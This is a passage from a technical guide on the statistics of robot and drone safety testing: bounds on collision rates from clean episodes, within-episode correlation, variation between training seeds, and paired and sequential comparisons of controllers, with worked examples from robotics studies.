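If the true collision rate is p, the chance that n independent episodes are all clean is (1 − p)^n. For 50 episodes, this chance is 60% at a rate of 1% but only 0.5% at a rate of 10%, so a clean test makes 10% implausible. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which the chance of a clean test is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

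For 50 episodes without a collision, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 5.8%. The Clopper–Pearson limit in the table above is higher, at 7.1%, because a two-sided interval allots half of the 5% error to the lower limit. With no collisions, the lower limit is zero and cannot be too high, so all 5% can go to the upper limit.

For large n, the formula gives a limit of about 3/n, because 0.05^(1/n) equals e^(−2.996/n) and 1 − e^(−x) is close to x when x is small. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Testers who want another confidence level can replace 0.05 in the exact formula, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends for clinical trials without adverse events. For 99% confidence, the approximation becomes 4.6/n.

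| Clean episodes | 95% upper limit | Shortcut 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 32 | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,800 | 0.17% | 0.17% |

The second row applies to the flights in which Zhang and colleagues had six real drones swap places 32 times without a collision. This result is compatible with a collision rate of up to 8.9% under the same conditions.

The upper limit on the failure rate differs from the chance that the next episode fails, though the two are easily confused. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on when software agents may act without human review, calculates both for ten trials without a failure. The upper limit is 26%. If all failure rates from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before the trials, the chance that the eleventh fails is 1 in 12, or 8.3%.

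A low upper limit on the collision rate per episode also allows many collisions over a long period. After 1,800 episodes without a collision, the true rate could still be 0.17%. At that rate, there would be an 81% chance of at least one collision in 1,000 further episodes.

A tester can use the same calculation to plan the number of episodes. To show that the collision rate is below 1%, a test needs 299 episodes if the plan allows no collisions, 473 if it allows one, and 628 if it allows two. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a test that allows no collisions needs 2,995 episodes.

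### 1,800 clean episodes without a safety filter

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, report one of the larger clean tests of a learned team. They wanted to avoid running a team-wide safety filter in flight because, with 20 agents, it took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between commands.

Their training therefore uses the filter, but the finished policy flies without it. The filter prevents collisions during training, but it also keeps the robots out of the near-collisions where the policy's commands matter most. To cover these cases, the researchers construct artificial states with robots close to an obstacle, a wall or one another. They compute the filter's command in each state and train the policy to imitate it, which is called distillation. In the hardest training setting, a standard reinforcement-learning policy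 trained without distillation collided in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was removed.

In the main simulated test, robots with a 15 cm radius start evenly spaced on a circle in a 10 m by 10 m arena, and each has to reach the opposite point. The obstacles change in every episode. There are six settings, because the robots command either their velocity or their acceleration, and the scene contains one robot with four obstacles, three robots with two obstacles, or three robots with four. For each setting, the researchers trained three policies from different seeds and ran each one for 100 episodes. With local sensing, where each robot senses only what lies within 2.5 or 3 m, none of the 1,800 episodes contained a collision.

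How small a collision rate this result supports depends on what the claim covers:

| Claim about | Clean trials | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average collision rate over all six settings | 1,800 episodes | 0.17% |
| Average over the four settings with three robots | 1,200 episodes | 0.25% |
| Collision rate in one setting | 300 episodes | 1.0% |
| Collision rate of one trained policy | 100 episodes | 3.0% |
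| Share of training runs in one setting that yield a policy with a collision in 100 episodes | 3 training runs | 63% |

The 0.17% limit from pooling all 1,800 episodes applies to the average collision rate across the six settings, even if their rates differ. Differing rates cannot make a test without collisions more likely than it would be if every setting had the average rate. The limit does not apply to each setting separately. For example, one setting could have a rate of 0.9% and the other five a rate of zero, which averages 0.15%. The average also gives each setting equal weight, so the limit does not apply to an operator who flies mostly in crowded scenes.

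Of the 1,800 episodes, 600 had a single robot, which could hit an obstacle but not a teammate, so the 0.25% limit is the relevant one for teams. The paper's abstract incorrectly describes all 1,800 episodes as having multiple agents.

Other tests in the same paper did produce collisions:

| Test | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|
| Full view of the scene, three robots, four obstacles, velocity commands | 7.3% |
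| Full view, three robots, four obstacles, acceleration commands | 8.3% |
| Full view, one robot, four obstacles, velocity commands | 0.3% |
| Full view, three robots, two obstacles, acceleration commands | 0.3% |
| Local sensing, five robots, four obstacles, velocity commands | 0.7% |
| Local sensing, 16 robots, two obstacles, acceleration commands, trained with three robots | 7.0% |
| Local sensing, 20 robots, random starts, acceleration commands, trained with three robots | 3.3% |

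Robots whose policies had a full view passed too close to the obstacles at narrow gaps. Robots with local-sensing policies waited instead, and with three robots and four obstacles, about 5% to 7% of them did not reach their goals. Policies trained with three robots led to no collisions in teams of up to eight.

A pooled upper limit depends on which settings are included. The five-robot setting, which appears only in the appendix, has a collision rate of 0.7%, which corresponds to two collisions in 300 episodes. Adding it to the six clean settings gives two collisions in 2,100 episodes and raises the upper limit from 0.17% to 0.30%.

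### Agents in the same episode are not independent trials

Agents collide in pairs and share the same surroundings, so failures cluster within episodes, as they did in the tests of LEARN. The 512 agent outcomes from a test with 32 episodes of 16 agents therefore provide less evidence than 512 independent outcomes would.

The within-episode correlation ρ measures this dependence. It is the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between episodes. If ρ is 0, one agent's outcome gives no information about the others. If ρ is 1, the agents in an episode either all collide or all stay safe. With K episodes of N agents and a true per-agent collision rate p, the variance of the measured rate is

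p(1 − p)/(KN) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for independent agents. The term in square brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. With 16 agents and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4. The 512 outcomes then carry about as much information as 512/4 = 128 independent ones, and the confidence interval is twice as wide as it would be for 512 independent outcomes.

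A correlation of this size is realistic for drones. If collisions are rare and each involves exactly two agents, the pairing alone makes the design effect about 2. On LEARN's straight course, 10 of 400 drone flights failed, all in 6 of the 50 runs. The correlation is between about 0.1 and 0.3, depending on how the failures were divided among those six runs, so the 400 flights give as much information as roughly 140 to 240 independent flights.

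The effective number of outcomes matches the variance, but using it in a binomial formula is only a first-order heuristic, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out. A more principled model, the beta-binomial, gives each episode its own collision probability. The correlation can also depend on what the tester measures. In one experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. A correlation measured for one collision threshold may therefore be wrong for another.

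If none of the 512 agents collides, the data contain no information about the correlation ρ. The upper limit on the per-agent collision rate is then 0.6% if the agents are independent and about 2.3% if ρ is 0.2. Counting only the 32 episodes gives a limit of 8.9%, which needs no assumption about ρ because the collision rate per agent can never exceed the rate per episode. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) likewise advises using the number of independent groups as the main sample size when the correlation is uncertain.

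### Variation between training runs

Training seeds and test episodes contribute separately to the uncertainty about a training method. With S training seeds and K episodes per seed, the standard error of the average collision rate is

√(σ²/S + w/(SK))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true collision rate across trained controllers, and w is the average variance of a single controller's yes-or-no outcomes.

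Suppose a method produces controllers whose collision rates average 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Three seeds with 100 episodes each give a standard error of 3.1 points. Running 10,000 episodes per seed lowers it only to 2.9 points, because there are still just three controllers. Ten seeds with 30 episodes each still total 300 episodes but reduce the standard error to 2.0 points.

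Papers often report a rate with a plus-or-minus figure, which may be a standard deviation or a standard error. The standard deviation measures how much individual values vary, and it does not systematically shrink as more values are collected. The standard error measures the uncertainty of their average and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent values. If per-agent safety rates have a standard deviation of 10 points across 32 episodes, their average has a standard error of 1.8 points.

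A standard error is meaningful only if the reader knows which values the average includes. Dividing the standard deviation of the 96 GCBF+ episodes by √96, for example, would ignore that they come from only three training runs. Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals have the same limitation. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot models, states that its Wilson intervals do not cover variation between seeds or the bias from choosing the best saved version of a model.

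### BRACE: a probability bound after training

*BRACE* (Choi, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) measures variation between training runs separately from variation between test episodes. Its controller steers a single simulated Crazyflie drone past obstacles in unknown wind, estimating the wind in flight and then adjusting the planned path. The arena has two or four wind zones, each of which pushes the drone horizontally with a force of 10% to 50% of its weight. An episode succeeds if the drone reaches its goal in time without a collision.

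The method comes with no proof of safety in advance. Instead, the researchers finish training, run N = 2,500 episodes with randomly drawn wind, count the m successes and compute a one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower limit:

true success rate ≥ B(0.05; m, N − m + 1), with 95% confidence

They trained five policies from different seeds and chose the one to report on separate validation episodes. They also computed the limit for all five:

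| Wind zones and force | Success of the chosen policy | Its lower limit | Lower limits of all five policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four zones, 10–50% of weight | 59.4% | 57.8% | 57.8–60.9% |
| Four zones, 20–40% | 81.1% | 79.8% | 77.5–81.3% |
| Two zones, 10–50% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 57.4–64.0% |
| Two zones, 20–40% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 78.5–99.8% |

The figures in the last row are consistent with a single failure in 2,500 episodes. They are strong evidence about the chosen policy, but another policy from the same training method has a lower limit of only 78.5%, so a developer who repeats the training once should not expect 99.8%. In the first row, the chosen policy has the lowest limit of the five policies, which can easily happen when the choice does not depend on the test episodes.

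Choi and colleagues also report the standard deviation across five batches of 500 test episodes, which is 2.9 points in the first row. Chance alone would produce about 2.2 points, so there is little sign of any other source of variation between batches.

In the BRACE hardware tests, the drone succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with opposing winds and 13 of 20 with wind from one side. The two-sided 95% intervals for the success rates are 56% to 94% and 41% to 85%, which are typical widths for tests with 20 flights. BRACE involves only one drone, so neither the simulated nor the real results include conflicts between neighbouring drones.

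### From clean episodes to a safe controller

A developer who has run n clean episodes may conclude that the collision rate in use is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95% confidence. The conclusion follows if four premises are true:

1. The episodes are independent.
2. The starting positions and disturbances have the same distribution in the test as in use.
3. The simulator reproduces the real motion and detects every collision.
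4. The developer did not use the results to choose the controller, the settings or the number of episodes.

Even then, the conclusion is only that collisions are rare. Calling the controller safe also requires deciding what collision rate is acceptable, which depends on how often the team flies and how much harm a collision does.

The premise that episodes are independent is the easiest to satisfy in simulation. GS and colleagues reset the simulator before every episode and draw the starting state and the noise afresh. The premise fails if the tester repeats the same start without random disturbances. A deterministic controller will then produce the same flight every time, so a hundred repetitions count as only one trial.

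Real operations may not reset between tasks. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulator for industrial robots, keeps each workplace as the last job left it, so one dropped part can cause the next failure. In a drone team, a weakened battery or a bent propeller could likewise cause a later failure. A limit from episodes with a reset is weak evidence about such chains of failures.

**Representative starts and disturbances.** A measured rate applies to the distribution of starts and disturbances that the tester sampled. In BRACE's four-zone test, the same policy succeeds in 81.1% of episodes when the wind force is 20–40% of the drone's weight and in 59.4% when it is 10–50%. The lower limit of 79.8% for the narrower range does not hold for the wider one, where the measured rate is 20.4 percentage points below it.

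If testers know how common each condition is in use, they can correct for a mismatch between test and real conditions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes weighting the test results by how often each class of conditions occurs in use. Suppose half of the drones' test episodes have crowded starts, with a collision rate of 8%, and the other half have open starts, with a rate of 1%. The average rate in the test is 4.5%. If only a tenth of real flights start crowded, the weighted rate is 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.7%. Weighting cannot correct for conditions that the test leaves out.

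The equations of motion in the filter-distillation study include no disturbances such as wind, actuator error or delay, so its 0.17% limit applies only to undisturbed robots. The main test also uses only one arrangement of starts and goals. Adding random wind would make the test more realistic, but even if no failures occurred, a worst-case search might still find a harmful sequence of gusts.

More simulated episodes cannot correct an error in the simulator. If real drones collide 2 percentage points more often than simulated ones, even a million collision-free episodes in simulation would not reveal the difference. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) warns that training and testing in the same simulator encourages policies to exploit its quirks. It tested robot-arm policies trained on real data, and found that their overall results in simulation correlated with their results on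 real robots. Such a correlation helps to rank policies, but it does not show that a policy with a 0.17% collision rate in simulation would have the same rate in reality.

Gadipudi and colleagues tested their policies in 18 flights of three or five real Crazyflie drones. In 17 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other, two of three drones with local sensing touched in a narrow opening between obstacles. The researchers attribute the contact to the policy, which commanded the drones to converging positions, rather than to errors in following those commands. The failure therefore more likely went unseen in simulation because the simulated layouts were unrepresentative than because the flight physics were inaccurate.

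One contact in 18 flights gives a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.1% to 27%. Even this wide range is only a rough guide, because the researchers arranged the obstacles by hand instead of drawing layouts at random. The flights also left out some real difficulties, since the drones flew a slower, scaled-down version of the simulated motion and got their positions from an external camera system.

**No selection after testing.** The filter-distillation study gives mixed evidence on this premise. The researchers trained 13 versions of the method with different training settings and tested each for 300 episodes with three robots and four obstacles, one of the six test settings in the pooled total. None of the versions had a collision, so choosing among them cannot explain the collision-free result in that setting. With 16 robots, the same versions had collision rates from 1.3% to 36%, so the three-robot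 test could not show which of them would work in larger teams.

Choosing when to stop also counts as selection. Suppose a controller's true collision rate is exactly 1%, and a tester wants to show that it is lower. The tester runs 299 episodes and accepts the controller if there are no collisions. If there are any, the tester continues to 473 episodes and accepts it if there has been only one. If there have been more, the tester continues to 628 and accepts it if there have been only two. Each of these tests alone would wrongly accept the controller about 5% of the time, but together they do so 9% of the time.

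Testers who want to check results as they arrive need a bound designed for repeated checks. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) constructs one for moving a policy from simulation to real use. The test adds trajectories in batches and approves the policy as soon as an upper bound on its expected safety cost falls below a set limit. Under the theorem's assumptions, the chance of approving a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit stays below the chosen error level, however many times the tester checks.

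## Comparing two controllers from few episodes

Suppose controller A has a collision in 2 of 50 episodes and controller B in 8 of 50. B's measured rate is four times as high, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.09. This is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if both controllers had the same true collision rate. The difference is not statistically significant by the conventional threshold of p < 0.05.

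### Fisher's exact test and the size of the difference

The 100 episodes contain ten collisions in total. If the controllers are equally safe, the ten could fall on any of the 100 episodes with equal probability, and the chance that exactly k of them are A's is

C(50,k) · C(50,10 − k) / C(100,10)

The probability is 3.8% for k = 2, 0.7% for k = 1 and 0.06% for k = 0, which adds up to 4.6%. A result at least as lopsided in the other direction has the same probability, so the two-sided p-value is 0.092.

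The p-value does not measure how large the difference is, so a report also needs a confidence interval for it. The variances of two independent rates add up, which gives the simplest version, with D = p̂(B) − p̂(A):

D ± 1.96 · √(p̂(A)(1 − p̂(A))/n + p̂(B)(1 − p̂(B))/n)

Here that is 12 ± 11.5 percentage points, or 0.5 to 23.5. The formula has the same weakness as the Wald interval for a single rate. Newcombe's method uses the Wilson limits of each controller instead, written l for the lower and u for the upper:

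lower limit = D − √((p̂(B) − l(B))² + (u(A) − p̂(A))²)

upper limit = D + √((u(B) − p̂(B))² + (p̂(A) − l(A))²)

The Wilson limits are 1.1% and 13.5% for A, and 8.3% and 28.5% for B. The interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 24.8 points. B could be about as safe as A, or it could have collisions in about 25 more episodes per 100 than A.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "equally safe"

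An interval from −0.2 to 24.8 points is very poor evidence that two controllers are equally safe. The test had too few episodes. If the true rates were 4% and 16%, Fisher's test with 50 episodes per controller would give a p-value below 0.05 in only about 37% of repeated experiments.

The same problem arises on real robots. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm try to put a toy carrot on a plate 100 times in each of two settings. It succeeded 68 times in the setting with fewer distracting objects and 59 times in the one with more, and none of their statistical tests found a significant difference. They warn that the distractors may still have reduced performance, and estimate that a reliable answer would take up to 500 trials per setting if the true success rates were 68% and 59%. *Power-of-Two Leaky Integrate-and-Fire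 Neurons for Event-Driven Vision-Language-Action Inference* (2026) notes that even in its comparison of robot policies on 2,000 paired episodes, the lack of a significant difference does not establish equivalence.

To support a claim of equal safety, the tester first chooses the largest difference in collision rate that would not matter, such as 3 percentage points. The data support the claim if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. To show only that a new controller is less than 3 points worse, only the upper limit must be below 3 points. If both controllers have a true collision rate of 2%, this second test needs roughly 340 episodes per controller for an 80% chance of success.

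### How many episodes a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. Testers often aim for 80%. The required number of episodes follows from two conditions. To be significant, the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, calculated as if both rates were equal. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must lie another 0.8416 standard errors above that threshold. Solving for n, the number of episodes per controller, gives

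n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.8416 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates and p̄ is their average.

| True rates | Episodes per controller |
|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,319 |
| 2% and 5% | 588 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 4% and 16% | 97 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |

Fisher's exact test is stricter than this approximation and needs about 650 episodes for 2% against 5%, and about 375 for 60% against 70%. The difference between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so halving it while their average stays about the same roughly quadruples the number of episodes needed. The formula applies to independent outcomes, so n must count episodes, not drones.

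### Testing both controllers on the same starts

A paired test gives both controllers the same starts and the same wind, so neither gets more of the difficult starts by luck. The tester should generate the wind before the flights, because if the simulator draws it during the flight from the same random number stream that the controller uses, the two controllers may get different gusts.

Suppose the 50 episodes from the opening example were paired, with these results:

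| | B has no collision | B has a collision |
|---|---|---|
| A has no collision | 41 | 7 |
| A has a collision | 1 | 1 |

McNemar's test uses only the episodes in which the controllers disagree. Let b be the number in which A alone collides and c the number in which B alone collides. If the two controllers are equally safe, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With m = min(b, c), the exact two-sided p-value is

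p = 2 · [C(b+c,0) + C(b+c,1) + … + C(b+c,m)] / 2^(b+c)

with a maximum of 1. For b = 1 and c = 7, this is 2 × (1 + 8)/256, or 0.07. The same totals of 2 and 8 collisions can produce other results. If B also collides in both of A's collision episodes, the counts are 0 and 6 and p is 0.03. If the controllers never collide in the same episode, the counts are 2 and 8 and p is 0.11. A paper should therefore publish b and c, as *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, does so that readers can see how few episodes a difference rests on. At least six disagreements, all in the same direction, are necessary for a p-value below 0.05.

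Pairing can save many episodes. Detecting a difference between collision rates of 2% and 5% with 80% power takes about 590 shared starts if the two controllers' collisions are unrelated. It takes about 430 if half of the safer controller's collisions occur from starts where the other also collides, and about 260 if all of them do.

Pairs flown from the same start are not independent. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a robot study with three pairs per scene, therefore uses a cluster bootstrap. This method resamples the scenes with replacement 20,000 times, keeping the repeats of a scene together, and recalculates the difference each time. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval. *Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026) notes that with repeated scenes the measured difference (b − c)/n remains correct, but McNemar's p-value no longer controls the error rate.

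### Which of NeHMO's differences hold up

NeHMO, the planner for robot arms, had a collision rate of 2% over 100 scenarios with two arms. The rate was 3% for a version trained without using the arms' mirror symmetry and 13% for an earlier reinforcement-learning policy. Chen and colleagues report no significance tests. They describe one set of 100 scenarios, so the outcomes were probably paired, but b and c are unknown because they publish only totals.

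The totals still limit what McNemar's test could give. For 2 collisions against 13, the planners may have shared both of NeHMO's collisions or neither, so b lies between 0 and 2 and c between 11 and 13. The last column of this table gives the resulting range of p-values:

| Compared with NeHMO's 2% | Collision rate | p, unpaired (Fisher) | p, paired (McNemar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeHMO without symmetry | 3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
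| Earlier reinforcement-learning policy | 13% | 0.005 | 0.001 to 0.007 |
| CHOMP | 14% | 0.003 | 0.0005 to 0.004 |
| Naive planner | 34% | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |

NeHMO collides significantly less often than the earlier policy, whether or not the outcomes were paired. The interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 19 percentage points. The version without symmetry also collides significantly less often than the earlier policy (3% against 13%, p = 0.016 in Fisher's test).

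The difference between 2% and 3% is a single collision, which is no evidence that symmetry improves safety. Chen and colleagues claim instead that exploiting symmetry gives comparable performance with half the training data. The interval for the difference in collision rates runs from −4.4 to 6.6 points, so the full method could be several points worse or better. "Comparable" fairly describes the measured rates, but the test is too small to show that the true rates are close.

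NeHMO's advantage over CHOMP in success rate (92% against 86%) is also uncertain. Fisher's test gives p = 0.26. A paired test could give anything from 0.03 to 0.29, and finding the exact value would require the individual results.

### PA-SaR: three controllers on 500 shared maps

Dimša, Grouev and colleagues (2026) made a much larger paired comparison in *PA-SaR*, a simulation of search-and-rescue robots. A single robot has 300 steps to find all 12 victims on a 35-by-35 grid that starts with two fires. On risky terrain, a random disturbance may push the robot into a neighbouring cell.

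The three controllers all plan a few steps ahead but treat this disturbance differently. The nominal controller leaves it out of its safety conditions. The fixed-tube controller enters a cell only if every neighbouring cell it could be pushed into is also safe. The adaptive controller applies that rule only where it predicts a push is possible, based on its estimate of the terrain and its confidence in its observations.

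| Controller | Finds all victims | Finds all victims without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 97.2% | 50.2% |
| Fixed tube | 35.0% | 34.4% |
| Adaptive tube | 81.6% | 81.2% |

Every controller ran on the same 500 maps. Dimša and colleagues applied exact McNemar tests to each pair of controllers under both criteria, and all p-values were below 0.001. They do not publish how many maps each pair disagreed on, but the collision-free totals of 406, 251 and 172 runs are far enough apart that those differences would be significant whatever the numbers of disagreements. For the closest pair (251 against 172), the p-value would be about 0.00015 even in the least favourable case, where no map was collision-free under both controllers.

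Which controller ranks best depends on the criterion. The nominal controller finished most often, but it collided at least once in 48% of runs. Neither tube controller hit a wall or a victim. The fixed-tube controller had significantly more collisions with fire than the nominal controller, possibly because it stayed in a burning cell when a push could have sent it back.

A further test ran the adaptive controller on the same 250 maps with different levels of error in its terrain measurements. The controller never collided with a wall or victim when errors were up to 0.2, but it did on nine maps when they were up to 0.4. The outcomes differed only on those nine maps, all in favor of the smaller error, so p is 2/2⁹, or 0.004.

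None of these three controllers is learned. The only learned part of PA-SaR is an exploration policy trained by reinforcement learning, which the researchers tested separately with one robot on 250 other maps. The policy's safety shield, the allocation of tasks to robots and the guidance of victims all follow hand-written rules. On its own, the policy found all victims in 43% of runs but averaged 118 collisions per run. With the shield and a fallback for when the robot stops making progress, it succeeded in 40% of runs and never hit a wall or a victim. The difference in success rate has a p-value of 0.42, but a rough interval for the effect of adding the shield and fallback runs from 12 percentage points worse to 6 points better.

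The multi-robot tests used hand-designed controllers too. Four robots with a central supervisor averaged 1 robot-to-robot collision per mission, compared with 16 for robots that worked separately (p = 0.008). The supervised team also had 86% fewer of these collisions than a team that shared its observations without a supervisor, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). A large average reduction can miss significance if a few runs account for most of the collisions. Dimša and colleagues did not adjust these p-values for the number of comparisons.

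### Many levels, metrics and baselines

A sweep over five wind levels, three rates and four competing controllers contains 60 comparisons. If the new controller were no different from its competitors, about three of the 60 would reach p < 0.05 by chance. If the comparisons were also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 95%.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. Holm's correction gives the same guarantee but is less strict. It multiplies the smallest of m p-values by m, the next smallest by m − 1, and so on. No adjusted value may exceed 1 or be lower than the one before it.

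The two-arm test of NeHMO has five competitors and two main metrics, success and collisions, which makes ten comparisons. The four against the naive planner and the planner with the older value network have tiny p-values and pass easily. The next four in order are:

| Comparison with NeHMO | Fisher's p | Multiplied by | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHOMP, collisions | 0.0029 | 6 | 0.017 |
| Earlier reinforcement-learning policy, collisions | 0.0055 | 5 | 0.027 |
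| Earlier reinforcement-learning policy, success | 0.015 | 4 | 0.059 |
| CHOMP, success | 0.26 | 3 | 0.77 |

The differences in collision rate remain significant after correcting for the ten comparisons. The improvement in success rate over the earlier policy, from 79% to 92%, is significant only without this correction.

The result of a correction for multiple comparisons depends on how the comparisons are grouped, so the tester has to choose the groups before seeing the data. *Measure First, Then Allocate* requires a registered analysis to specify them. The study of 2,000 paired episodes treats 16 of its 25 comparisons as exploratory and splits the nine main tests into two groups, which it corrects separately. *NeutronGym* reports more than a dozen uncorrected p-values but treats a result as confirmed only if its p-value is below 0.001.

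### Why a few training seeds are not enough

The tests so far compare trained controllers. A claim that one training method is better than another also has to account for the variation between training runs.

Suppose a tester trains three controllers with each of two methods, and all three from the new method have lower collision rates than all three from the old one. If the methods were equivalent, every set of three controllers would be equally likely to have the lowest rates. There are 20 such sets, and two of them separate the methods perfectly, one in each direction. A two-sided permutation test therefore gives p = 2/20, or 0.10, which is the smallest p-value possible with three controllers per method. With four per method, the smallest is 2/70, or about 0.03.

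The number of seeds needed for 80% power is approximately

S = 2σ² · (1.96 + 0.8416)² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation of the collision rate between training runs and d is the difference in average rates. If σ is 5 percentage points, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 44 training runs per method. If σ is 2 points, about seven or eight are enough. Testers rarely know σ in advance, but a few pilot runs give a rough estimate.

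*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known warning about this problem. The researchers trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Most earlier papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs. By repeatedly drawing small sets from their 100 runs, the researchers showed how much the published scores depended on luck. One algorithm that appeared worse than another in the literature was probably better. The median score needed 50 to 100 runs to be reliable, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed would be enough.

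Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting intervals and the spread of results over all runs. They advised against significance tests because readers tend to treat the threshold as decisive and mistake a non-significant result for proof of no effect. Their figure of 50 to 100 runs is based on game scores, so it does not carry over to collision rates. The tests of GCBF+ and of filter distillation used three training runs per setting, which is too few for a permutation test comparing either method with a competitor in one setting.

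### Stopping early without inflating the error rate

Checking the results repeatedly raises the error rate of Fisher's test, as it does when testing a single rate. Sequential tests allow repeated checks by requiring stronger evidence at each one.

STEP, the method of Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, requires the tester to choose the maximum number of trials and the acceptable false-alarm rate in advance. For each possible number of trials, a computer then works out which pairs of success counts justify stopping. It distributes the false-alarm risk evenly over the trials, so a maximum of 500 trials and a total risk of 5% allow 0.01% per trial. The table gives some of their results with robot arms:

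| Task | Measured success rates | Maximum trials per policy | STEP decides after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel, real robot | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Put a carrot on a plate, real robot | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
| Put a spoon on a towel, simulated | 8% and 39% | 500 | 36 |
| Put an eggplant in a basket, simulated | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
| Stack cubes, simulated | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

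The cube task most resembles a comparison of collision rates, because both rates are near the end of the scale. Two earlier sequential methods needed 329 and 417 trials for it. Over the three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, up to 32% fewer than the earlier methods. Each of the three tests had a false-alarm rate of 1%, so by the Bonferroni bound the chance of at least one false alarm was at most 3%.

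STEP works only with yes-or-no outcomes. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend early stopping to any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a task that a robot completes. Their method, N-SCORE, starts with an evidence value X of 1 and updates it after every pair of trials:

X(n+1) = X(n) · [1 + ξ · (r(new) − r(old))]

Here r is each policy's score, and ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly one result counts. The tester stops and declares the new policy better once X reaches 20. If the new policy is not better, X does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality.

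For the drones, let r be 1 for an episode without a collision and 0 otherwise, and let ξ be 0.5. An episode multiplies X by 1.5 if only the old controller collides, halves it if only the new controller collides, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. After seven episodes of the first kind and one of the second, X is 8.5, so the test continues. After eight of the first kind and none of the second, X is 25.6, which is enough to stop the test. N-SCORE itself adjusts ξ during the test, using only earlier results.

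In a set of simulated tasks with partial credit, N-SCORE needed 70% fewer trials than a fixed test of 200 per policy and over 50% fewer than STEP did with yes-or-no outcomes. On real robots, it needed about 45% fewer trials than a fixed test of 50. The savings over fixed tests depend on the size of the fixed test, and the researchers call their choice of 50 arbitrary. Using graded scores also changes what is being compared. A test of the average separation between drones may reach a decision quickly, but a controller with a larger average separation can still collide more often.

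Both methods assume that every trial is an independent draw from the same distribution. On hardware, a worn motor or a change in lighting can violate this assumption. Neither method accounts for variation between training runs unless each trial uses a newly trained controller.

### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis directly gives the probability that A is safer than B. The tester starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each collision rate seemed beforehand, and updates it with the data. If all rates from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely, k collisions in n episodes give a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1.

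*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto et al., 2024) uses this method to compare two policies that make two robot arms flip and serve a pancake. Policy A succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and policy B in 11 of 17. The probability that B is actually better is 11%. The paper also shows that the same percentages from ten times as many trials would make A's advantage clear, so papers should report counts along with percentages.

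For 2 collisions against 8 in 50 episodes, the calculation gives a 97.4% probability that A is safer. This result depends on the prior, although it seems much stronger than a p-value of 0.09. The calculation treats the two rates as unrelated and equally likely to take any value, which makes large differences plausible before any data are seen. A sceptical tester might instead start with a 50% probability that the rates are exactly the same, for instance because B is a minor revision of A. The data would lower that probability only to 49%.

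Bayesian results are easier to use in decisions, because the tester can combine the probabilities with how harmful a collision would be. But a tester who checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as the probability that one controller is safer passes 97.5% will still too often declare a difference between equally safe controllers. A report should state the prior and show whether another reasonable prior changes the conclusion.

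### A test plan for the eight drones

Suppose a developer has a new training method and wants to show that it makes the eight drones safer in wind. The developer expects the collision rate per episode to fall from 5% to 2%. The tester writes down these choices before the first test flight:

| Choice | Plan |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The new controller collides in fewer episodes than the old one in wind of up to 0.5 m/s² |
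| Wind | Random gusts with a correlation time of 1 s, different for each drone |
| Collision | Any two drones come within 10 cm, including between time steps |
| Safeguard against drones that stay put | The success rate per episode may fall by less than 5 points |
| Episodes | 700 new starts, each flown once by both controllers in the same wind |
| Main test | Exact McNemar test at the 0.05 level, after all 700 starts |
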